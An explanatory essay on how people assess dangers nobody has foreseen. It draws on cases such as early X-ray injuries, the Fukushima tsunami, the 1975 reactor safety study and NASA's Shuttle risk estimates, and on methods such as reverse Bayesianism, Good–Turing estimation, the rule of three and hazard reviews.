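Assessors can also know every fault that contributes to an accident without having considered them together. A blowout was an obvious danger for any drilling rig, but the one that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 followed an unusual combination of failures. The crew misjudged a pressure test and missed signs that fluid was entering the well, the system for diverting gas was overwhelmed, and a valve meant to seal the well failed. An analyst with a list of 20 possible faults would have 4,845 combinations of four to consider, and could easily miss the one that happened.

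It also matters whether a search could have found the danger at the time. Assessors can reasonably be blamed for missing a danger that a week's reading or a simple experiment would have shown, but not one that depended on science nobody had yet done. In 1979 a consulting engineer told a Canadian inquiry into uranium mining that unknown unknowns are phenomena for which there is neither prior experience nor a theoretical basis. His definition is too narrow because it leaves out dangers that people could have worked out from existing theory but didn't.

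| Danger | People assessing it | What they had thought of | Could a search have found it then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden crack in the Brockton boiler | The inspector, 1904 | Such cracks were a known danger | Not in that boiler, because no test could detect one |
| Lithium-7 adding to the force of Castle Bravo | The bomb's designers, 1954 | They expected lithium-7 to do almost nothing | Yes, by measuring its reactions with fast neutrons |
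| Mosquitoes spreading yellow fever | French doctors in Panama, 1880s | Apparently not, though a Cuban doctor had proposed it in 1881 | Yes, by reading his work and testing it |
| CFCs destroying ozone | Everyone, 1930 | Nobody had thought of it | No, because the chemistry and the instruments did not exist |

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) rightly describes Castle Bravo as a failure to anticipate a deadly possibility latent in nature, but the designers had at least considered what the lithium-7 would do. The doctors in Panama were in a worse position because they didn't know that mosquitoes spread the disease. They stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, which gave mosquitoes a place to breed and helped the disease spread.

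### X-rays

Jason Crawford used X-rays as his example of a danger that nobody guessed at first. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in November 1895. In early 1896 the physicist John Daniel X-rayed a colleague's head for an hour with the tube about half an inch from his hair, and three weeks later the hair fell out. Other people reported sore eyes and burned skin that year, but some experimenters, including Nikola Tesla, blamed ozone from the electrical equipment.

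Clarence Dally, a glassblower who worked for Thomas Edison, tested X-ray tubes by holding his hand in the beam. He developed burns and then cancer, and surgeons amputated both his arms. He died in 1904, aged 39, and Edison gave up working with X-rays.

A careful physicist could have suspected some of this in January 1896. Röntgen had reported that the rays darkened photographic plates, so they could cause chemical changes. His pictures showed the bones of a hand as dark shadows inside paler flesh, so the body was absorbing some of the rays. Physicists also knew that ultraviolet light, another invisible ray, affected photographic plates, and in 1889 the Swedish doctor Johan Widmark had shown that it could burn skin. These facts gave a reason to ask whether X-rays might burn people too.

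The early evidence about X-rays was not enough to be sure that they would injure people. X-rays darken photographic plates, but so does ordinary light, which people live in unharmed. Radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz had produced a few years earlier, had passed through experimenters without any obvious effect. The best a physicist could have concluded was that X-rays might injure people, and that somebody should test them on an animal before using them on patients.

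Such a test would have been easy, but it would have shown the burns only if the experimenter kept watching long enough. Someone who checked the animal the next day might have declared the rays safe. In late 1896 the American engineer Elihu Thomson deliberately exposed one of his fingers to the rays, and it took about a week to become red, swollen and painful. Burns were therefore an unknown unknown at first, but a few weeks of testing would have revealed them.

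Cancer was harder to foresee. Surgeons knew that old burn scars sometimes became cancerous, so after the first X-ray burns somebody could have guessed that these injuries might do the same. Confirming it would have taken years. The first report of an X-ray cancer came in 1902. Genetic damage was even harder to foresee, because biologists in 1896 had no theory of genes. In 1927, Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies.

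Radiation safety limits were based on the harms that people knew about. In 1934 an international committee recommended a limit for workers of 0.2 roentgens a day, or 50 roentgens over 250 working days, to prevent visible injuries such as reddened skin. The present international limit averages 20 millisieverts a year. It is roughly 25 times lower because it also allows for cancers that appear decades later, which the 1934 committee could not have done from knowledge of burns alone.

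Radiologists knew by the 1920s that X-rays could injure people, but many other people did not. From then until the 1950s, many shoe shops had X-ray machines that showed customers their feet inside a new pair of shoes, and many parents put their children's feet in the machines without suspecting any danger.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The water flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, the cooling failed, and three reactors melted down. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had calculated a higher wave three years earlier, though people often call the disaster unforeseeable.

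Part of the evidence was a Japanese chronicle's account of the Jogan earthquake of 869, after which the sea flooded the plain around Sendai, north of Fukushima, and drowned about a thousand people. Geologists later found sand left by the tsunami far inland, above similar layers from earlier tsunamis. In 2001 Koji Minoura and colleagues estimated that such tsunamis came every 800 to 1,100 years, and pointed out that more than 1,100 years had passed since 869. If they happen at random, once every 1,000 years on average, the chance of one during a plant's 40-year life is about 4 per cent.

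TEPCO's own estimates rose as it took account of more evidence.

| Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant |
|---|---|
| Original design, from the Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 metres |
| Revision in 2002, from a standard engineering method | 5.7 metres |
| Calculation in 2008, from a model of the Jogan earthquake | About 9 metres |
| Calculation in 2008, from a government earthquake assessment | 15.7 metres |

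The government's 2002 assessment was that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off that coast, with a chance of about 20 per cent in 30 years for the whole trench and about 6 per cent for any particular stretch. TEPCO's executives doubted that the assessment was reliable enough to use for the plant. In July 2008 they asked a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method, and did not build new defences in the meantime. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

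TEPCO had thought of a wave above the plant's ground level, calculated its height and put off acting on it, so such a wave was not an unknown unknown for the company in 2011. The wave best fits Aven's category of events that people know about and judge negligible, although the executives had not shown that the probability was negligible. They treated a disputed estimate as no reason to take even a cheap precaution, such as watertight doors for the rooms that held the generators.

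The earthquake's size did surprise specialists. Most Japanese seismologists had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake on that fault, and the official assessments did not include one. Whether the disaster was foreseen therefore depends on how one describes it. But the plant's managers needed to know how high the water might rise, not which earthquake would cause it. The Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the earthquake, shut down safely. The company that built it had put it nearly 15 metres above the sea.

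Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives should have acted. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages, and a higher court reversed the decision in 2025. They disagreed about whether the 2002 assessment was credible enough to require action. This is a hard question about a known unknown, and people avoid it when they call the tsunami unimaginable.

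### Decisions with an incomplete list

Decision theorists use "unawareness" to mean not having a possibility in mind, as distinct from being unsure how likely it is. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, defines a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in a decision there and then, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, someone can be unaware of a danger because she lacks the concept needed to think of it, or because she knows about it but doesn't think of it when deciding.

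Whether a possibility counts as an unknown unknown depends on whose awareness is in question, as one of their examples shows. When Icelanders built their first hydroelectric plant in 1904, the effect of coal on the climate played no part in the choice. Svante Arrhenius had published his calculation of that effect eight years earlier, so some scientists knew of the possibility, but the people who chose the plant did not.

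In the standard model of a decision, a person starts with a list of all the relevant ways the world might be, and her probabilities for them add up to 100 per cent. New evidence moves probability between the items or rules some out, but it never adds one. A possibility missing from the list is left out of the calculation, so it has no probability, not even zero.

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the gap with a conservationist in Australia who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or carry on digging it up by hand. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the moth will eat the cactus. She values success at 100 and failure at −10, for the wasted effort, so releasing the moth has an expected value of 89. Then somebody points out that the moth might eat native plants instead. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of this, half of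 the original 10 per cent chance of failure, and values the damage at −2,000, the expected value falls to −10.5.

Her original list was logically complete, because the moth would either eat the cactus or not. But "not" covered two very different outcomes, and she had thought of only one. In the real case in the 1920s, the moth destroyed the cactus and did little harm in Australia. Cane toads, which Australians released in 1935 to eat beetles in sugar cane, became a serious pest.

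### Reverse Bayesianism

Someone who discovers a new possibility has to assign it a probability. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) propose reducing the probabilities of all the old possibilities proportionally, so that their ratios to each other stay the same.

Suppose a pump has failed, and an engineer thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the cause is a worn bearing and a 25 per cent chance that it is a blocked inlet. A colleague tells her about a third possible cause, a corroded seal, and she gives it 20 per cent. She divides the remaining 80 per cent so that the bearing is still three times as likely as the inlet, which gives the bearing 60 per cent and the inlet 20 per cent.

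The name comes from running the ordinary Bayesian rule backwards. If the engineer inspects the seal and finds it sound, she removes it from the list and scales up the rest, so the other two probabilities go from 60 and 20 per cent back to 75 and 25. This makes the rule attractive when the new possibility gives her no reason to change her mind about the old ones. However, she has to get the seal's 20 per cent from somewhere else, such as the repair records of similar pumps.

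In other cases the old ratio should change. Suppose an inspector finds metal fragments in packaged food and believes they came from one of four machines, each equally likely. Three of the machines are in the north hall and one is in the south hall, so the chance is 75 per cent for the north hall and 25 per cent for the south. Then she learns that the south hall has a second machine, which she had never heard of and considers just as likely as the others. Each machine now has a 20 per cent chance, so the north hall's chance falls to 60 per cent and the south hall's rises to 40. The ratio drops from 3:1 to 3:2.

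The rule still works for the four original machines, which remain equally likely, but it fails for the halls because the new machine is in only one of them. Applying the rule only to the most detailed possibilities on the list may not solve the problem, since a later discovery could divide those too. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, discusses counterexamples to the rule that the philosopher Anna Mahtani published in 2021. He proposes that a person first work out how the new possibility fits among the old ones, and only then decide how to share out the probability. The inspector would therefore identify which hall the new machine is in before changing any probabilities.

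A discovery can also rule out an old possibility. Many doctors once thought that the bedding of yellow fever patients spread the disease. In 1900 American army doctors in Cuba had volunteers sleep in soiled bedding for weeks, and none of them caught it, while others fell ill after mosquito bites. A doctor who learned of these results could not keep the old ratio between the probability that bedding was the cause and the probabilities of other causes, because the first had dropped to almost zero. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the original model to allow for discoveries that rule out something people had thought possible.

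In a summary for a Stockholm University seminar, Stefánsson wrote that he and Katie Steele do not think people should always keep the ratio, and that they defend a more restricted rule. They start from a maxim that *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes as the Bayesian ideal of learning, which is to leave alone any belief that the new information doesn't directly affect. The maxim is sensible, but applying it requires judging which beliefs the information affects. The inspector can do this easily because she knows where the machines are. With a new kind of hazard, people may not yet understand how the new possibility relates to the old ones.

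### Expecting a surprise

People can also suspect that their list is incomplete before they discover what is missing. They can't predict which new possibility they will think of, for the same reason that MacIntyre's Stone Age man could not predict the wheel without inventing it. But Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to have missed something. One example is solar radiation management, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Even its supporters admit that science can't yet predict all the consequences of using it worldwide. A government choosing between it and painting roofs white could reasonably expect more surprises from the global scheme, without knowing what they would be.

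Expecting surprises counts against an action when the bad ones are likely to be larger or harder to undo, as they would be if the whole world depended on that action. The expectation alone is not a reason to reject an action, because some surprises may be good.

The simplest way to include this expectation in a calculation is to add a catch-all entry for "something else". Bostrom did this in his 2002 list of ways humanity might suddenly become extinct. He ranked the entries roughly by how probable he thought they were and put "something unforeseen" seventh, just above physics disasters. He left out supernovae and several other dangers as too unlikely, and deliberately did not count them as unforeseen. He gave the catch-all no probability and said the order was mainly meant to start a discussion.

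Some defenders of the standard model think that adding an entry for "something else" solves the problem of unawareness. Suppose the engineer with the broken pump had originally given 60 per cent to the bearing, 20 to the inlet and 20 to "something else". When she heard about the seal, she could have given it 15 of the last 20 per cent and left 5 for causes she still hadn't thought of, without changing the other probabilities. The entry also stops her from treating her list as complete. But this method depends on the initial 20 per cent, and the theory provides no way to choose that number.

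The rules of probability require only that the entries add up to 100 per cent, so "something else" can get 1 per cent or 50, as long as the others share what is left. The engineer can estimate how often bearings wear out because she knows what a worn bearing is, but she can't do the same for causes she can't describe. What the entry covers also depends on what else is on the list. On a list written in 1900, "something unforeseen" would have included nuclear war, which has its own entry on Bostrom's list.

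Evidence doesn't easily correct a bad starting figure either. Suppose an inspector assigns a 95 per cent probability to the known causes of corrosion in a new kind of pipe, and 5 per cent to "something else". She then finds a strange pattern of pits that the known causes would produce one time in ten. To update her figures by Bayes' theorem, she needs to know how often an unknown cause would produce the same pattern. If it would do so one time in 100, the probability of "something else" falls to about 0.5 per cent. If it would always do so, the probability rises to about 34 per cent. She can't choose between these answers without knowing something about the cause.

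In Karni and Vierø's (2014) model of choice, a person acts as if she assigns a probability to discovering unknown consequences and a value to whatever those consequences might be. Suppose a manager refuses a new refrigerant, although it is worth 10 more than the old one on every outcome she can list. If she values an unlisted disaster at −500, her refusal makes sense when she thinks its probability is more than about 2 per cent. If she values it at −5,000, about 0.2 per cent is enough. We can't tell from her refusal alone which value and probability she has in mind. Even with a complete record of her choices, we could learn how worried she is but couldn't tell whether her worry is justified.

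To find out whether her worry is justified, she would need evidence from outside the theory, such as how often earlier hazard lists for similar chemicals turned out to be incomplete. For some records of this kind, statisticians can estimate how much is still missing.

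## How much can be estimated about hazards nobody has named

A list of known hazards gives some evidence of how much it leaves out. If nearly every new incident at a factory repeats an old one, the list is probably close to complete, but if many incidents are the first of their kind, more surprises are likely. Alan Turing and Irving Good worked out how to estimate how likely such surprises are at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), biologists now estimate the same quantity to decide how many more genomes to sequence in search of unseen genetic variants.

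### Kinds of incident seen only once

Suppose an analyst sorts a chemical plant's 200 incident reports by type and finds 30 types that appear only once. To estimate the chance that the next report will be of a new type, the Good–Turing method divides the number of types seen once by the total number of reports. Here that gives 30 ÷ 200, or 15 per cent.

To see why this works, suppose the analyst picks one of her 200 reports at random and pretends it arrived last. It would have been the first of its kind only if none of the other 199 was of the same kind, which is true of 30 reports, or 15 per cent. If incidents keep happening as they have so far, the next real report should have about the same chance of being of a new kind. The chance that at least one of the next ten will be of a kind missing from her list is then about 80 per cent.

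*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the method's worst-case average squared error at about 0.6 divided by the number of observations. With 200 reports, the typical error is at most five or six percentage points, whatever mixture of incidents the plant produces. This is accurate enough to tell 15 per cent from 50, but not to measure a rare danger. If every kind of incident had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero. If the true chance of a new kind were one in 1,000, that estimate would be only a tenth of a percentage point too low, but someone relying on it would ignore the danger altogether. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can keep the error small relative to such small chances without further assumptions about how common the different kinds are.

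The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts the reports. If she separates leaks by make of valve, 60 reports might each be the only one of their kind, and the estimate would double to 30 per cent. Both figures could be right, because a leak from a new make of valve counts as a surprise only if she sorts leaks by make.

The method assumes that the incidents are independent and that their causes stay the same. But a well-run plant removes the cause of each incident it discovers. If the plant has 100 incidents a year, about 15 of them should be new kinds. If its engineers eliminated every known kind, only those 15 would remain. The share of incidents that are new kinds would rise from about 15 to 100 per cent, even though the plant had become much safer.

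A change of technology is a worse problem because it can create hazards that were impossible when people wrote the old reports. Counting refrigerator accidents in the 1920s, for example, could not have shown that CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm a surprise will do. The 15 per cent might consist entirely of jammed doors and mislabelled drums, or it might include an explosion. To judge how severe an accident could be, the analyst has to look at the plant instead of the reports. If the plant stores ten tonnes of chlorine, for example, no accident there can release more chlorine than that, whether or not anyone has thought of the cause.

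### A record without failures

Even a record with no failures can be used to estimate an upper limit on the risk. If each trial has probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95 per cent upper limit, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For a surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a death, the limit is 1 per cent. The true death rate among her patients could be higher, but the chance of seeing no deaths in 300 operations would then be less than 1 in 20.

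By this rule, it takes 3 million trials without a failure to support a claim that the risk is below one in a million, or about 4.7 million trials if one fails. Airlines worldwide make 3 million flights in about a month, but the world's 440 or so power reactors would need nearly 7,000 years to accumulate 3 million years of operation between them.

People can easily overestimate how many trials they have. Boeing put a 737 fuselage through 150,000 pressure cycles, but every cycle tested the same new piece of metal. As evidence about a fleet of ageing aircraft, the test was closer to a single trial, and one success provides almost no information about a small risk. Counting each cycle as a separate trial would misleadingly limit the risk of a major crack to one in 50,000 per flight.

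### The 1975 reactor study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, assessed their safety in 1975, when the operating record was too short to rely on. Commercial reactors of the water-cooled types used in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record showed only that core melts probably happened less than once every 67 reactor-years.

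The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead estimated the chance of a core melt from the failure rates of parts. Its analysts drew event trees, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They also drew fault trees, which trace the failure of a system back to its pumps, valves and operators. They then calculated a probability for each path to a melted core and combined them, which gave about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

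Backup pumps reduce risk only to the extent that their failures are independent, and the same is true of the backup arguments for the safety of CERN's collider. A flood or a bad repair might disable two pumps at once, and an analyst can include such a shared cause in the fault tree only if she has thought of it.

The NRC acknowledged that there was "no way of proving" that the team had considered every accident sequence, but it thought the team's systematic approach made an important omission unlikely. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis later complained that the study had greatly understated its margin of error.

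*WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, argued from experience that the estimate could not be too low. At the time, the record seemed to contain no core melts. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had overheated in 1979, but nobody had yet looked inside it. Inspections later in the 1980s found that about half of its core had melted.

### What counts as a core melt

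How the 1975 estimate compares with later experience depends on which accidents are counted. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, counts Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, by Rose and Sweeting (2018), leaves out military and experimental reactors but adds a core melt at a Scottish power reactor in 1967. In a later set of questions and answers, NRC staff discuss a count by Thomas Cochran that includes an American demonstration reactor and treats Fukushima as three accidents because three reactors melted. The staff also give a figure for American reactors alone.

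The last column of the table shows the probability of at least that many accidents if the 1975 estimate were right and accidents were independent.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance if the 1975 estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, among American water-cooled reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 | 17% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
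| The same three and the Scottish reactor | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 0.7% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the demonstration reactor and three at Fukushima | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 | 0.015% |

The American record is therefore compatible with the estimate, and it is the only one of the four limited to the country and reactor types that Rasmussen's team studied. The Chernobyl reactor had a very different design. The worldwide records suggest a rate four to eight times higher than one in 20,000, but the last row exaggerates the conflict by counting the three Fukushima meltdowns separately, though one tsunami caused them all. Separate counting makes sense for predicting how many reactors will melt, but not for judging how surprising the record is.

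Benjamin and colleagues also calculate an early rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, ten times the 1975 estimate, because Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. This rate is probably too high, since a count that stops soon after an accident tends to overstate how often accidents happen.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute the gap to hazards that risk analyses had left out, and this explanation is more useful than the exact ratio. At Three Mile Island, poor control room instruments kept the operators from understanding what was happening, a problem the 1975 calculation had not included. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time didn't cover. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk. One such accident in about 15,000 reactor-years is close to the 1975 figure, so in their view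 the study was roughly right about the hazards it included. But the agreement could easily be luck, because it rests on a single accident.

*Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju 2016) argues that the accident record rules out the industry's calculated accident frequencies at a very high confidence level, even if safety standards differ between regions and over time. The NRC staff object to estimates from worldwide records because these treat all reactors as alike. Risk estimates for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and operators have changed their plants since the accidents. The staff consider the worldwide figures too coarse for regulating a particular plant, but accept that a large gap between the record and the calculations should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

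The objection is sound, but an analyst who models one plant in detail, including its pumps and flood defences, will still leave out the accidents nobody has thought of. The historical record includes those accidents, but only as an average over plants that may not resemble hers. In the NRC staff's collection of recent estimates for 61 American reactors, the typical figure is again about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. For new designs, estimates go as low as one in 25 million, and it would take 75 million reactor-years without a core melt to support that figure.

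For less serious accidents, even the counts are doubtful. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) notes that there is no authoritative, comprehensive public record of accidents at nuclear plants. Rose and Sweeting found about 13 known accidents and incidents per 1,000 reactor-years in the United States and fewer than four elsewhere. They could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or people there were better at finding out about them.

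They also found signs of learning, since the yearly chance of an accident or incident at a reactor fell from 1 per cent in 1963 to 0.4 per cent in 2010. Core melts are too rare to show such a trend. The world's reactors ran for roughly 5,700 reactor-years from 2012 to 2024 without one. If the rate were one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, a run that long without one would happen about one time in five. If it were one per 20,000, it would happen about three times in four. The record since 2012 is therefore mild evidence for the lower rate.

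### NASA's margin for what the analysts missed

If calculations regularly leave something out, engineers can add a margin for it, as they do for unexpected costs in a budget. Benjamin and colleagues tried to work out how large the margin should be for "unknown and underappreciated" risks, meaning those that nobody has identified and those that people know about but underestimate.

The main case is the Space Shuttle. In 1982, consultants relying on engineering judgement put the chance of losing the crew on a flight at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. In 1983, another analyst relied more on failure data and estimated about one in 35. Long afterwards, NASA analysts reconstructed the risk at each launch, using a detailed model and everything learned from the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. They put the risk for the first flight at one in 12.

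Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight, after 24 safe flights had made NASA confident. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss could only rule out a risk above about 12 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. If the risk had been one in 12 on every flight, the Shuttle would still have had about a one in eight chance of completing 24 flights safely.

Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents, to estimate what a careful analyst could have calculated beforehand. Just before Challenger's last flight, the reconstructed risk was about five times what such an analyst could have calculated. The risk also rose at times. When NASA stopped using Freon, a CFC, to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, more debris struck the Shuttle, and the estimated risk rose by about 80 per cent.

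The early histories of rockets are similar. Among 15 launch systems that had made at least five flights by 1999, 21 of the first 75 launches failed (28 per cent), compared with about 7 per cent over all flights. Benjamin and colleagues use these histories and a few others to suggest how large the missing risk is likely to be relative to the calculated risk.

| Kind of system | Missing risk as a multiple of calculated risk | Main example |
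|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, with the risk no longer falling | 0 | Several mature launchers |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety first | About 1 | Delta |
| New, with some time pressure or new technology, but not every unfavourable condition | About 2 | Atlas |
| New technology and strong time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | Space Shuttle |
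| The same under extreme pressure | Up to 9 | Early Soyuz and Molniya |

Suppose a space agency will accept at most a one in 100 chance of losing a crew, and the spacecraft belongs in the fourth row. The total risk is then about five times the calculated risk, so the calculated risk must be no higher than one in 500.

When the margin is a multiple of the calculated risk, an analyst who overlooks half the hazards her colleagues would have found calculates a lower risk and so adds a smaller margin, although she needs a larger one. Benjamin and colleagues partly deal with this by requiring that the calculation be thorough and agree with experience of similar systems. Their margin would not have been large enough to correct the 1982 estimate for the Shuttle, which was between about 80 and 800 times too low. Their method also depends on finding a similar system, which is hardest for the newest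 technologies.

We also can't learn much about unknown unknowns from the Shuttle's accidents. Engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam could damage the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues class both hazards as underappreciated. The margin therefore mostly measures how much people underestimate dangers they already know about.

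The risk from hazards nobody has named shrinks as experience accumulates. In the programmes studied, it fell by half after about 40 flights, because engineers corrected each fault once a failure had exposed it. A rocket that starts with a 28 per cent failure rate would have about eight failed launches over those 40 flights. Makers of uncrewed rockets might accept this, but the owners of a nuclear reactor could not.

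### What hazard reviews miss

A margin allows for unidentified hazards, but engineers can also look for them in a hazard review. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the drawings of a plant pipe by pipe, using guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For a cooling-water pipe, the team asks what could cause no flow, too much flow or backward flow, and what would happen next. *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) describes how HAZOP went from a tentative method in the early 1970s to an almost universal one.

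HAZOP's guide words help a team notice possibilities it would otherwise overlook. But Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that HAZOP can't guarantee a complete list of hazards. They think only an approach that treats the plant and its people as one system can provide one. Such an approach may well find more hazards, but no method is guaranteed to find one that depends on science nobody has done.

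The direct way to test a hazard review is to keep its list of hazards and compare it with what later goes wrong. *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (1981), by J. R. Taylor of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, an early researcher on the problem, studied how complete a risk analysis was in practice while a chemical plant was being built and operated. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) analysed one unit at several stages of design and construction. Repeating the analysis gives analysts a chance to catch hazards that were not visible in the first drawings.

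Such comparisons mostly measure how well a review finds common problems. Suppose a review listed 90 of the 100 problems that engineers discover while building a plant and running it for ten years. Its measured completeness is 90 per cent. Suppose it also missed ten hazards that each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident in any year. There is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them will cause an accident in those ten years, so the score would probably stay the same even if one of them could destroy the plant.

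Before anything goes wrong, engineers can also estimate how many hazards a review has missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Two teams review the same plant without consulting each other. Suppose the first finds 40 hazards, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it is equally good at finding all hazards, its 30 are 60 per cent of the total, which must be 50. The teams found 46 between them, so both missed about four.

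This works only if the hazards one team finds are no easier than the others for the second team to find. In practice both teams will notice the obvious hazards, which makes the estimate of missing ones too low. If the plant had another 20 hazards that depended on chemistry neither team knew, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be four.

Teams also miss hazards when they leave part of an operation out of their reviews. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people while workers were restarting a unit, and the hazard reviews had not considered start-up. The team could have found that gap without any new science by asking the usual questions about start-up, which everybody knew would happen.

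### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

All these methods depend on somebody surviving to keep the record. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this dependence makes the past look safer than it was. They called the missing part of history the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom had raised a similar problem about particle colliders.

Suppose 1,000 planets like the Earth each have a 50 per cent chance of being hit by a catastrophe that kills everyone nine times in ten. The catastrophe hits 500 planets, and people survive on 50 of them. Adding the 500 planets that escaped leaves 550 with people. Only 50 of these, or 9 per cent, have the catastrophe in their history. A historian who relied on such records would estimate the chance at 9 per cent instead of 50.

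Critics deny that this is a bias. Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) rejects the claim that unobservable catastrophes distort estimates from the historical record as survivorship bias would. The EA Forum's *anthropic shadow* page lists Toby Crisford's "Against Anthropic Shadow" (2022) among the replies.

How strongly a clean record suggests a low risk depends on whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet with a clean record want to know whether the chance of the catastrophe was 50 per cent or 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 would have a clean record at the higher risk and 900 at the lower, so a clean record favours the lower risk by 1.8 to 1. But if the inhabitants take their survival for granted, they should compare only the planets that still have people. If one catastrophe in ten leaves survivors, 91 per cent of those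 planets have a clean record at the higher risk and 99 per cent at the lower, which favours the lower risk by only about 1.09 to 1.

John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports counting survival as evidence. A prisoner faces 50 marksmen, who all fire, and he survives. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to think they meant to miss. The comparison is weaker for a catastrophe in the distant past, because nobody was alive beforehand to wonder whether they would survive it. It fits new technologies better. People born before the first nuclear weapons, for example, were in the prisoner's position and could reasonably take their survival as some evidence of how dangerous the weapons were.

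The roughly 80 years since 1945 without a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation are weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the record has no bias and each year counts as a separate and similar trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of only about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, such a war would be more likely than not within 17 years.

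## Preparing for accidents nobody has foreseen

People can prepare for surprises even when they don't know which precautions are missing, by limiting the damage an accident can do and by getting better at recovering from it. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose work supplied some of the alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner checked, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that this is usually a better strategy than trying to predict and prevent dangers.

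### Wildavsky's case for resilience

Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his definition of resilience: "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". For example, a rule that keeps a drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe is a form of anticipation, while a drug industry that can quickly produce a treatment for a new disease provides resilience.

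Wildavsky's targets included the British economist David Pearce, who wanted to keep technologies out of use until somebody had solved the problems they would create. Wildavsky called this kind of policy "trial without error". He had already argued against it in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the magazine American Scientist written four days after the Three Mile Island accident began. His case has three main premises.

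Wildavsky's first point is that most predicted dangers never do serious harm, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones will. He was thinking of every danger that somebody could imagine. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes the nightmares that might occur as "potentially limitless". Allan Mazur found that more than half of the warnings he examined were valid, but those warnings had gained enough support to cause a public controversy.

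His second premise is that guarding against every danger uses up the resources people need to cope with the one that happens. Suppose a region faces 100 dangers, each with a 1 per cent chance of striking in any year, and preventing each one costs 5 a year, or 500 for all of them. A team that can respond to any of the dangers costs 30 a year. Three teams cost 90, and there is only about a 2 per cent chance that more than three dangers strike in the same year. The teams arrive after the damage has begun, so suppose each danger does 20 of harm before they control it. On average one danger strikes each year, so the teams and the harm together come to about 110 a year. The teams might also be able to handle a danger that nobody had foreseen.

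Now suppose one of the 100 dangers would do 50,000 of harm before the teams could control it. Its expected harm is 500 a year, so it is well worth paying 5 to prevent it and leaving the other 99 to the teams. Wildavsky similarly proposed in his letter to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they occurred.

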